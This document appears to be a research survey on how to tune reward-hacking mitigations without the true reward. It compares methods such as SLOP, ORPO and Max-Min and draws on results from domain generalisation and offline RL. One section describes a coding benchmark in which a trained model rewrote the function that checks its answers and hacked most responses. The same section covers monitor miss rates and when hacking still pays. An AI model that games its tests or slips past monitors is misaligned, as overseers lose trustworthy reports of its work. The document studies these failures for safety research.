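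The table gives the percentage of 1,119 other questions that each approach answered correctly, averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200. The SLOP column uses the version that always picks the highest-scoring answer.

| Model writing the answers | One random answer | Equal weights | Top best-of-n baseline | Calibrated SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
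| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

SLOP beats equal weights, which need no gold reward, by 7.3, 10.0 and 5.4 points with the first three models and ties with Phi. The best-of-n baselines rank answers by the score of one of the four models or by the sum of their scores, and the table shows only the best result. SLOP beats that result by 3.4, 2.8 and 1.4 points with the first three models and trails it slightly with Phi.

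The smaller margins are better evidence for the method, because picking the best-performing baseline also uses correct answers. If Wang and colleagues picked that baseline by its results on the 1,119 test questions, it may even have a small advantage, because its score would be partly due to chance, whereas the SLOP weights came from separate questions.

Access to the labels does not guarantee a good result. Wang and colleagues also used the same 200 questions to compute weights with a formula based on the averages and correlations of the models' scores. When Gemma wrote the answers, those weights gave 43.4%, slightly worse than a random answer and 19 points below the weights from gradient ascent.

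One experiment compared SLOP directly with HedgeTune on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. One model answered the questions, and an artificial proxy reward favoured the correct answer with adjustable accuracy. Both methods were calibrated on the same 200 questions. When the proxy's accuracy was 40% or lower, HedgeTune gave it no weight, which left the answering model's own accuracy of 63.4%. SLOP gained from such poor proxies by giving them negative weight. Always taking the model's most likely answer would have given 66.1% without any gold reward, so this baseline beats calibrated HedgeTune when the proxy is poor.

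A fair baseline for a method calibrated with gold scores should be tuned on the same scores. Best-of-n can use them to set n and pick a scoring model, and PPO can use them to choose a checkpoint and a penalty coefficient. A stricter test would also let the baseline add the gold-scored answers to the reward model's training data. If a method beats only an untuned baseline, the result mostly confirms that gold scores are valuable.

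### Ground-truth labels in a coding benchmark

In programming tasks, a full set of tests can serve as the true reward. A coding benchmark from December 2025 uses labels from such tests at several stages. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B to solve LeetCode problems but left a loophole that let the model write its own version of the function that tests its answers. A response counts as a hack if it passes only the model's version. Without intervention, the trained models hacked in about 79% of their responses to the evaluation problems.

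Two of the interventions use a monitor that flags suspected hacks. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of a flagged answer, and the other excludes the answer from training. The most accurate monitor was the ground-truth label, which reduced hacking to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with exclusion. Training with this monitor uses information from the true reward, so these figures show the best a monitor could achieve. The developers also simulated weaker monitors by flipping 10% or 30% of the labels.

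The other monitors did not receive labels during the language model's training, but the developers used labels to build them. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. They trained it on labelled answers, some of them from models that had already learned to hack, and set its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%. The second was a language-model judge, whose instructions they revised after trying several versions on the same labelled data. A designer facing an unknown hack would not have labelled examples of it.

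The penalty was a fixed number, equal to the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer earned 3 points and proper formatting earned 0.5, so an undetected hack earned 3.5. If the monitor misses a fraction m of hacks and the penalty is P, a hack earns 3.5 − (1 − m)P on average. An honest but wrong answer earns 0.5, so hacking stops paying better than honest failure only if

$$P > \frac{3}{1-m}$$

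With P = 3, hacking is the better option if the monitor misses any hacks. At a miss rate of 10%, a hack earns 0.8 on average. One of the three runs with the 90%-accurate monitor did learn to hack, and the developers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have reduced a hack's average reward to −0.1. But a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

To choose P well, a designer therefore needs an estimate of m, which can only come from checking a sample of answers against the truth. That estimate may not stay valid during training. In the runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end.

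## How results changed in other fields when tuning could not use the true score

Some researchers in other fields have tuned the same algorithms with and without a score that they can compute on a benchmark but users will not have. Three fields provide good measurements of the difference. In domain generalisation, a program learns from several sources of data, such as scans from several hospitals, and must then work on a source it has never seen. In unsupervised domain adaptation, it may also train on examples from the new source, but without their labels. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from recorded runs. The signal left for tuning in these fields is incomplete or comes from a different source of data. A proxy reward is a worse guide because training on it pushes a program towards the proxy's errors, which does not usually happen with the signals in these fields.

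### Domain generalisation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine algorithms on seven image collections. Each collection contains several domains, for example photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each domain in turn, they trained on the other domains and measured accuracy on the one left out. The simplest algorithm, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training images and ignores which domain they came from. The other eight try to learn patterns that hold in every domain. Later researchers have often reused the test software, DomainBed.

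Each algorithm had 20 random settings for each hidden domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among them by three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* holds back a fifth of the images from each training domain, pools them, and keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains without one of the training domains and tests on it, does this for each of them, and keeps the setting with the best average. The chosen setting is then trained again on all of them.
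- *Test-domain validation* is oracle selection, and uses images from the hidden domain. Each setting gets one query at the end of training, so the oracle cannot also pick a checkpoint.

They graded the winner on other images from the hidden domain, so luck in measurement adds little to the oracle's advantage. They repeated the whole study three times with new random settings. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the seven collections.

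| Algorithm | What it does | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | seeks features for which one classifier is best in every domain | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DRO | gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | trains on blends of images from different domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
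| MLDG | practises generalising from some domains to others | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | matches the mean and covariance of features across domains | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | matches whole feature distributions | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | matches them with the help of an opposing network | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | does the same within each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No algorithm beat plain training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) by more than one point under any of the selection rules. With training-domain validation, ERM exceeded the best published accuracy on four datasets, including Office-Home, where it reached 67.5% compared with 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) helped, so this result does not show that the earlier algorithms are ineffective.

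Tuning with the oracle instead of training-domain validation raises each algorithm's score by 1.8 to 3.2 points, while the best and worst algorithms under training-domain validation are only 1.7 points apart. An algorithm can therefore come out ahead just because it was tuned with the oracle and its competitor was not. IRM tuned with the oracle beats ERM tuned with training-domain validation by 2.2 points, but it loses by 1.0 when both use training-domain validation and wins by 0.3 when both use the oracle.

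That small win comes from a single collection, Colored MNIST. Its images are handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label, but the strength and direction of the correlation vary by domain. With oracle selection, IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST rises from 51.8% to 70.2%, and ERM's from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six collections, IRM trails ERM by an average of 1.8 points under the oracle. Colored MNIST is also where leave-one-domain-out validation fails badly. ERM's accuracy falls to 34.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

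This is the part of DomainBed that most resembles a proxy reward. A network that relies on colour does well on held-back images from domains where colour is a good clue, but fails where the link is reversed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues more generally that misleading correlations in the validation images are a major reason careful selection without the test domain lowers reported results.

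Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings, and they call an algorithm without such a rule incomplete. They accept oracle results for an incomplete algorithm as a step in research, provided that researchers label them as such and limit access to the test domain. They also warn against comparing oracle results with baselines tuned without an oracle, because this favors the new method. In the reward-hacking experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the baselines were tuned on the true reward, which biases the comparison against the new method.

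### What later domain-generalisation studies found

Some papers continued to select models on test data after the recommendation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) does so and openly describes it as consulting an oracle. *PEER pressure* (2025) also tuned its method on the test data, following earlier work, but then repeated the selection with two validation sets that contained no test data, and the method still beat the baselines. Repeating the selection this way takes little extra work and answers the objection to tuning on test data better than labelling the results as oracle-selected does.

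Other researchers have dropped the oracle or given it a minor role. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses training-domain validation to prevent leaks from the test data, but doubts that it is the best way to select models. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensors, mainly uses training-domain validation and also reports oracle results. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) objects to comparing algorithms by oracle results because an algorithm with more settings and training tricks has more freedom to fit the test data. The DomainBed figures only partly fit this argument. ERM gains 1.9 points from the oracle, less than most algorithms, but DANN, which has more settings, gains 1.8.

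Losing the oracle can lower scores much more when it was also used to choose checkpoints. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing checkpoints from the same training runs, the oracle and validation on the training sources. One network scored 1.03 points below plain training with source validation and 2.80 points above it with the oracle. Source validation recovered about 53% of the oracle's gain in one of the two kinds of test and about 26% in the other.

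Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, looked for a selection rule that would close the remaining gap. On eight tasks from two image collections, Zaveri trained 64 settings and measured each one's hidden-domain accuracy. Training-domain validation picked settings that were on average 0.94 points worse than the best of the 64, and leave-one-domain-out validation picked settings 2.06 points worse. After seeing these results, Zaveri designed a rule that shortlists the 16 settings with the best training-domain validation scores, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out accuracy minus the spread between domains.

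Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on two further collections with 14 hidden domains. On average, it beat ordinary training-domain validation by 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. All 14 of its choices scored higher than validation's on the rule's own measure of robustness, but on the hidden domain only five scored higher and nine scored lower.

The two-stage design is worth copying in research on reward hacking, because a designer can apply a rule without using the true score even if the rule's inventor used true scores to devise it. The coefficient σ/5 from the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues is such a rule and needs the same kind of test.

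The small size of the losses is less likely to carry over to reward hacking. In Zaveri's first eight tasks, the ranking of settings by training-domain validation had an average correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on the hidden domain. Performance on familiar images predicts performance on unfamiliar ones fairly well, as long as the network hasn't been trained to exploit the difference. In reward hacking, the setting with the highest proxy return often has the worst true return.

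### Unsupervised domain adaptation

Suppose someone has labelled photographs of animals and many unlabelled drawings, and wants a program that recognises animals in the drawings. Adaptation algorithms train a network on both sets, for instance by making its internal features similar for photographs and drawings. To choose among the trained networks, the user needs a validator, a score that estimates accuracy on the drawings without needing their labels.

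*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined how researchers had selected models in practice. Of 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 came with official code, and in 30 of those the code selected models using all the target labels. Six papers claimed to use one of three label-free validators, but the code for five of them used the target labels instead.

Musgrave and colleagues then reran algorithms from 20 papers with 100 random settings each, at first with oracle selection for all. The algorithms' scores were closer together than the literature suggested. In papers from 2021, the best algorithm's average lead over DANN, the older algorithm also in DomainBed, reached 20.3 points on one Office-Home task. In the new tests, the largest lead on any Office-Home task was 7.9 points, or 5.3 when DANN worked on a different layer of the network.

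The next experiment replaced the oracle with validators on 11 tasks. Information maximisation (IM) gives higher scores to networks whose predictions are confident for each image and evenly spread over the classes. Deep embedded validation (DEV) measures errors on labelled source images, giving more weight to those that resemble target images. Soft neighbourhood density (SND) checks whether each target image has many close neighbours in the network's features. The experiment also included SND with its sign reversed. Each validator chose the algorithm, setting and checkpoint together. The table averages the reported target accuracies over the 11 tasks, in per cent. The filter discards networks whose accuracy on source images is below 98% of the unadapted network's accuracy.

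| Validator | Without the filter | With the filter | Oracle on the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 68.2 | 68.7 | 82.6 |
| DEV | 3.1 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| SND | 3.2 | 3.2 | 82.2 |
| SND reversed | 44.2 | 63.8 | 82.2 |

Even the best label-free choice loses about 14 points, which is more than the gap between the best algorithm and DANN on most tasks. These choices also relied partly on target labels, because Musgrave and colleagues set the 98% threshold by looking at the networks with the best target accuracy and reversed SND after seeing that it seemed to correlate negatively with accuracy.

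The failures of DEV and SND are close to reward hacking. Without the filter, both picked networks that did about as well as random guessing on every task. SND gives a high score to a network that puts all the target images into one cluster and so cannot tell any classes apart. DEV divides by a variance, so its score can become enormous when that variance is close to zero. Yet within a task, DEV's rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.40 and was never below 0.14. Nobody had trained a network to maximise either score, but the search covered so many networks that picking the top scorer was enough to expose the flaw. A proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on ordinary behaviour can fail in the same way.

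Changing the validator can also change how the algorithms rank, because some lose more than others. With DEV and the filter, the algorithm GVB lost an average of 16.0 points relative to the oracle, while DC lost 3.0. GVB had led DC by about 1.5 points on the same 11 tasks in the oracle experiments, so DC would be the better choice for a user who relies on DEV. However, the losses varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points for GVB, so this ranking may not hold on a new task.

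### How far adaptation has come since

The sequel by the same group, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), found that using even the best validators often meant selecting checkpoints worse than an unadapted network. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) reports a milder change. Eleven adaptation methods ranked above training on the source alone when the settings were chosen using target labels, and nine did when they were chosen using a realistic validator.

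Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on medical images in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, with ten algorithms, 13 validators and more than 80,000 trained networks. Over 11 transfers between hospitals, patient groups or types of scan, the oracle averaged 84.5% accuracy and the best validator for each transfer averaged 78.2%. Xiong and colleagues point out that they needed target labels to know which validator was best, so a hospital without such labels would probably do worse.

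Part of the gap may be luck, though. For the brain scans, the oracle checkpoint was selected from more than a thousand by accuracy on about 100 scans, and its reported score came from those same scans. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from 100 scans is about 3 points. Luck matters less for the largest gap, 10.6 points, which came from a chest X-ray collection with several thousand images.

Their results also show that a conclusion can depend on the validator. In one transfer between two sets of brain scans, the best adapted network chosen by the oracle scored 93.2%, against 88.2% for the best unadapted one. With the validator DEV-N, the scores were 85.7% and 80.9%, so adaptation helped by about as much. With the validator InfoMax, they were 83.2% and 84.2%, so a user would have done slightly better not to adapt. The scores varied by several points between data splits, so the reversal is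 only suggestive.

Validators were fairly informative about the checkpoints of a single algorithm but much less so across algorithms. In the same transfer, error on source images had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among one algorithm's checkpoints, but −0.04 among the leading checkpoints of all the algorithms. A proxy-based rule might similarly pick a sensible coefficient for one penalty but be no help in choosing between two penalties.

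A hospital has two options that a designer with only a proxy reward may lack. It can ask a radiologist to label a few scans. When Xiong and colleagues simulated this with 25 brain scans, or 5% of the images in the other transfers, average accuracy rose to 79.5%. The hospital can also spot a collapsed network, because such a network gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis. A policy that exploits a proxy may be harder to spot, because it can look excellent on everything its designers measure.

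### Offline reinforcement learning

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) reports results for one algorithm tuned in two ways. The algorithm, RAMBO, learns a simulator of the environment from recorded runs and trains a policy inside it. Because the policy can exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as other policies exploit a proxy, RAMBO keeps altering the simulator to make the current policy do worse, while requiring the simulator to still predict the recorded data. The two most important settings are the length of the simulated runs and the weight on making the policy do worse. Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations on each task: short runs with the alterations, long runs with them, and long runs without them.

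For online tuning, they trained five seeds of each of the three combinations, measured the returns in the real task (itself a simulation) and reported the best one. They call this the most common practice for algorithms of this type. For offline tuning, they used a heuristic that needs only information from training. The algorithm estimates the value of its own policy as it learns. The heuristic adds the average estimate at the end of training to its variance over the last 100 iterations, and picks the combination with the lowest sum. They then trained five new seeds with that combination.

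Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Summed over 12 tasks with simulated walking and running robots, online tuning scored 826.2 and offline tuning 785.5, a loss of about 5%. On six maze tasks, the totals were 67.0 and 37.8, a loss of about 44%. Rigter and colleagues describe the overall loss as slight, which is fair for the robot tasks but not for the mazes.

They also publish the scores of all three combinations, so it is possible to apply other rules to the original runs.

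| How the combination was chosen | Robot tasks (total of 12) | Maze tasks (total of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three by real returns | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| Heuristic, new seeds | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| Heuristic, original seeds | 778.0 | 39.6 |
| Always long runs with alterations | 740.1 | 35.0 |
| Always long runs without alterations | 684.2 | 45.8 |

On the robot tasks, the heuristic achieves nearly half of the oracle's improvement over the better of the two fixed choices. On the mazes, it does worse than never altering the simulator. Nobody could have known beforehand which fixed choice would suit which group of tasks, but the comparison shows that a heuristic can work well on one group and fail to help on another.

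Only the heuristic's choices were rerun with new seeds, so the online totals could contain selection noise. The six robot tasks where both rules chose the same combination show little sign of it, since the original runs total 512.9 and the new runs 519.0. The whole difference comes from the other six tasks, where the rules disagreed and online tuning was 46.8 points ahead.

The heuristic also made some of its good choices by small margins. On one task with a hopping robot, its two lowest values were 262.4 and 263.4. The combination it picked scored 96.6, and the runner-up scored 36.7. A slightly different estimate would have lowered the score on that task by about 60 points, more than the gap between the two totals.

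RAMBO has the highest total score on the robot tasks with either online or offline tuning, but offline tuning shrinks its lead over the best rival, MOReL (773.0 in total), from 53.2 points to 12.5. The standard deviation of RAMBO's offline total is 40.4, so the smaller lead is weak evidence that RAMBO is better. The offline result is still the more informative comparison, because Rigter and colleagues list MOReL among the algorithms that rely on online tuning. Real returns also had some influence on the offline version. Rigter and colleagues put the combination without alterations on the list of candidates because it had worked well on some of the datasets, and for some mazes they chose how to generate the simulated runs by performance.

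*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes unreported online tuning as a continuing problem and discusses earlier work on how rankings change with the number of online evaluations. Offline tuning has meanwhile improved. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on four tasks, an online tuning method needed between 5,000 and 36,000 additional environment steps to match the paper's offline method.

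These results are partly encouraging for work on reward hacking, because they show that a rule can do well by treating high scores as suspect. Picking the combination with the highest estimated value would have favoured policies that exploit the simulator, and RAMBO's heuristic does the opposite. But the heuristic's warning signs come from prediction errors. The recorded rewards in those experiments are the real ones, so an inflated estimate is wrong, and more data can correct it. An agent that stands in the tomato garden's sprinkler does collect a high proxy reward at every step, so its estimated value can be stable and accurate, and more recorded runs would only confirm it. Preferring low proxy values would not solve the problem either, since that rule tends to pick the strongest penalty.

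## Ways to choose settings without the true reward

Neither high nor low proxy returns reliably indicate good settings, so a designer needs other information. It can come from an assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward, from tasks where the true reward is known, from recorded runs, or from the system's user.

### Selecting by the worst-case return

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng choose settings by the return a policy would earn if the true reward were as unfavourable as it could be. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's behaviour. To make these functions comparable, they give each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over that behaviour, and rescale the proxy in the same way. Their method, Max-Min, trains a policy to solve

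$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi, R)$$

where the script R is the set of all these functions.

The inner minimum has an exact formula. Let P be the policy's return on the rescaled proxy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between its occupancy measure and the reference policy's. Every reward function in the set is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes rP. The remainder does the most harm if it is low where the new policy spends extra time, and it can then cost up to √(χ² − P²). The worst-case return is therefore

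$$W_r(\pi) = rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a policy with P = 0.9 has a worst-case return of 0.19, and one with P = 0.7 has −0.15. The bound behind ORPO, the occupancy-penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues, gives 0.17 and −0.17 for the same policies. Both formulas are positive exactly when P exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so they guarantee an improvement over the reference for the same policies.

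Like ORPO's formula, Max-Min needs a value for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that choosing ORPO's coefficient by true reward is "infeasible in practice". They instead trained Max-Min at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the value whose policy had the highest worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 in traffic, 0.7 in the pandemic testbed, 0.9 in glucose, and 0.4 in both the tomato garden and the language-model testbed.

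Their appendix also lists the true return at every r in the four simulators, so readers can check the rule. The traffic figures are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Testbed | Reference policy | r kept | True return at that r | Best of the nine | Average of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 | −750 | −733 | −1,186 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | 0.7 | −11.01 | −11.01 | −14.83 |
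| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.9 | −48.2 | −33.3 | −100.6 |
| Tomato garden | 5.96 | 0.4 | 8.24 | 8.24 | 4.38 |

In all four simulators, the values of r that Liu, Sun and Zheng kept do better than the reference policy, while a value picked at random would on average do worse. The kept values achieve all of the best possible gain in two simulators, about 94% of it in traffic and 68% in glucose. Few rules for choosing settings without the true reward have done as well on a reward-hacking benchmark.

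In the garden, however, 0.4 has a published worst-case return of −1.37, and six of the other eight values score better, led by 0.2 with −0.72. Choosing 0.2 would have given a true return of 7.79, which still beats the reference. The published scores leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visited, and the policy trained at 0.4 spent the least time on those. Including them would make 0.4 better than 0.2 only if each such visit could lower the reward by about 300 standard deviations or more.

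### Problems with the worst-case criterion

The nine scores are not on the same scale, because each policy is scored at the r used to train it. For a fixed policy with a positive P, the worst-case return rises with r, as Liu, Sun and Zheng note. At r = 1 the set contains only the proxy, so the rule would compare proxy returns. The rule therefore favours high values of r, and in glucose it chose the highest available.

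Scoring every policy at the same r would remove this bias but can reveal another problem. In the garden, with r set to 0.4 for scoring, the policy trained at 0.1 has a worst-case return of −1.12, better than the −1.37 of the policy trained at 0.4. Yet its true return is 0.13, so it waters almost nothing. It spent about 0.14% of its time on states and actions that the reference never visited, and the score does not count these.

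The policies trained at r = 0.1 earned less true reward than the reference policy in all four simulators, even though a low r should be the cautious choice because it allows for a wider range of true rewards. The reference policy has P = 0 and χ² = 0, so its worst-case return is exactly zero at every r. The Max-Min policies that Liu, Sun and Zheng kept all have worst-case returns below zero, from −0.10 in the language-model testbed to −268 in traffic. The criterion was useful for ranking the trained policies, but it did not show that any of them was safe. A designer who included the reference policy among the candidates would always have kept it.

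Worst-case return also ranks ORPO's policies less accurately than Max-Min's. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained ORPO in the glucose environment with nine different coefficients. The run with the highest worst-case return had a true return of −88.1 thousand, below the reference, although another run reached −50.9 thousand.

If experts can score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating r from those scores and, for caution, using the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 independent scores and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. That is too wide to guide the choice in traffic, where Max-Min beat the reference policy at r = 0.3 and 0.4 but not at 0.5. They also propose a policy that minimises the largest regret over all values of r, but leave this for future work.

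### Max-Min against ORPO

Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's official code hardly trained the discriminator, which estimates how far the policy has moved. In traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4, which is what guessing gives (2 ln 2, or 1.39). With more training, the loss fell to about 0.2. The undertrained discriminator may be one reason ORPO's results matched its theory only loosely. They call the version with the extra training ORPO\*. This training is slow in some simulators, and raised the time for a glucose run from about 7 hours to 37.

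ORPO and ORPO\* both ran with ORPO's recommended settings. The table gives true and worst-case returns, and higher is better for both.

| Testbed | Measure | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | true | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| | worst case | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | true | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| | worst case | −5.31 million | −4.46 million | −63 |
| Glucose | true (thousands) | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
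| | worst case | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato garden | true | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| | worst case | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | true | 16.51 | not run | 16.32 |
| | worst case | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |

In the comparison of Max-Min with ORPO, each method mostly does better on the measure that guided its tuning. The table supports the main claim that Max-Min consistently has better worst-case returns than ORPO, but Max-Min was trained to maximise worst-case return, its r was selected by that measure, and the other methods were scored at the same r. ORPO's recommended settings come from experiments that selected settings by true return, and ORPO has the higher true return in three of the five testbeds.

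Max-Min's wins on true return are more informative than its losses, because ORPO had the advantage of being tuned on the true reward. Max-Min wins clearly in the pandemic testbed and by a small margin in glucose. The pandemic result also shows that a recommended setting can fail when other researchers rerun it, since ORPO scored −12.84, worse than the reference policy's −12.01.

Comparing Max-Min with ORPO\* isolates the effect of the new objective better, since both train the discriminator equally well. Their true returns are almost identical in the pandemic and glucose testbeds, and Max-Min is moderately ahead in traffic and the garden. ORPO\* has the better worst-case return in the garden, and Max-Min would overtake it only if a visit to an unfamiliar state could reduce the return by more than about 13,000 standard deviations, which seems implausible when the reward counts tomatoes. ORPO\*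 was also at a disadvantage because its coefficient was meant for a discriminator that barely worked. A better discriminator changes the estimated distance and so the strength of the penalty, but Liu, Sun and Zheng do not report retuning the coefficient.

In another, less circular test on the traffic and pandemic testbeds, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the features in the true reward at each of several correlations with the proxy, then scored the finished policies with every set. Max-Min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

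A variant, Linear Max-Min, considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. In the pandemic testbed, it had the best true return of all the methods (−9.90), but its worst-case score fell from 0.65 to −0.17 when the evaluation used the true reward's features, which include the political cost that the proxy omits. The same problem arises when a designer overlooks an important feature.

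### A coefficient or distance fixed in advance

A designer can skip the search and use ORPO's formula, λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is again the proxy's standard deviation. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried the coefficients it gives for nine guesses of r. The table shows how many of the nine runs had a higher true return than the reference policy.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato garden | Total |
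|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, coefficient from the formula | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 15 of 36 |
| Max-Min | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 13 of 36 |

A wrong guess of r has little effect on ORPO's coefficient, which falls only from 0.99σ to 0.6σ as r rises from 0.1 to 0.8, but an error in σ changes the coefficient proportionally. This may explain why all nine runs in the garden scored below 1. Laidlaw and colleagues had scored 7.99 and 8.61 there with coefficients of σ and σ/2, which are nominally in the same range, so the two experiments probably used different values of σ. Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that ORPO would need a broader search than their formula-based range allowed.

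The designer can avoid the problem of scale by fixing how far the policy may move from the reference. The training program then raises the coefficient when the policy is beyond that limit and lowers it when the policy is within it. Multiplying every proxy reward by ten changes the coefficient but not the policy that training aims for.

A limit on χ² also limits the possible harm. ORPO's theory caps the proxy gain at σ√χ², and the same cap applies to gains and losses under any reward function R with standard deviation σ_R:

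$$\big|J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)\big| \le \sigma_R \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

A designer who can accept losing half a standard deviation of true reward can therefore cap χ² at 0.25, without knowing r or assuming anything about the proxy. But the cap also limits any gain to half a standard deviation.

The guarantee depends on measuring the distance correctly. A discriminator no better than chance would give an estimate near zero even for a car parked permanently on the ramp. The right distance also varies with the method, as Gao and colleagues found when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling.

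### Settings carried over from other tasks

Researchers can also tune on tasks where they know the true reward, freeze the settings, and test them on new tasks. *D4RL* (2020) and *RL Unplugged* (2020), two collections of recorded runs for offline reinforcement learning, set aside some tasks for tuning in the real environment and ask researchers to report results on others without such tuning. This resembles the position of a designer who has seen similar problems but cannot measure success on the current one.

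In reward hacking, such a transfer can fail badly. Of the nine values of r in the Max-Min experiments, 0.4 gives the best true return in both the traffic and garden testbeds. Using that value in the other two would have given −19.21 in the pandemic testbed and −113.5 thousand in glucose, far below the reference policies' −12.01 and −79.7 thousand. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 beat the reference in the pandemic and glucose testbeds but fail in the other two. No value of r beats the reference in more than two of the four.

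This is a problem for Liu, Sun and Zheng's rule of thumb. They suggest starting with a moderate r when nothing is known about the correlation, because training at about 0.3 to 0.4 gave robust policies in traffic and the garden.

Choosing r by worst-case return carried over between testbeds better than any single value of r did. It led to values from 0.3 to 0.9, and each beat the reference in its own testbed. ORPO's coefficient may transfer better than Max-Min's r, since σ/5 avoided hacking in all four simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Both the procedure and the coefficient still need the kind of test on new tasks that Zaveri ran.

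Imitation learning has a similar problem. An agent learns to copy an expert whose reward can't be observed in practice, yet most papers use that reward to choose settings. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and tested substitutes for the hidden reward. The agents were sensitive to their settings, but choosing by a substitute often gave reasonable ones.

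That success depends on having an expert worth copying. An imitator should resemble the expert as closely as possible, so it makes sense to select imitators by resemblance. But a designer whose reference policy is merely acceptable wants to improve on it, and selecting the policy that resembles it most would favor the strongest penalty for departing from it.

### Ranking policies from recorded runs

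The goal of offline policy selection is to rank trained policies without running them, using records of another policy's behaviour. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues tested how well this works when the records contain the real reward. They trained 256 policies for each of ten simulated control tasks, varying the algorithm, network size, learning rate and length of training. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual return.

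Their preferred method, Fitted Q Evaluation, trains a network Q to predict the return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the prediction towards

$$Q(s, a) \approx r + \gamma\, \mathrm{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\big[Q(s', a')\big]$$

where r is now the recorded reward, not a correlation. The average prediction at the start of a run estimates the policy's return. These estimates were much less inflated than the ones that the learning algorithms had produced during training, and ranking by them usually led to a policy close to the best. Policies that stayed near the recorded behaviour were easier to judge. The estimates were least accurate for D4PG, an algorithm that is free to move away from it.

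Fitted Q Evaluation has settings, such as the size of its network, and someone has to choose those too. Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a "chicken-and-egg situation" in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They developed a practical version of BVFT (batch value-function tournament), which has almost no settings to tune.

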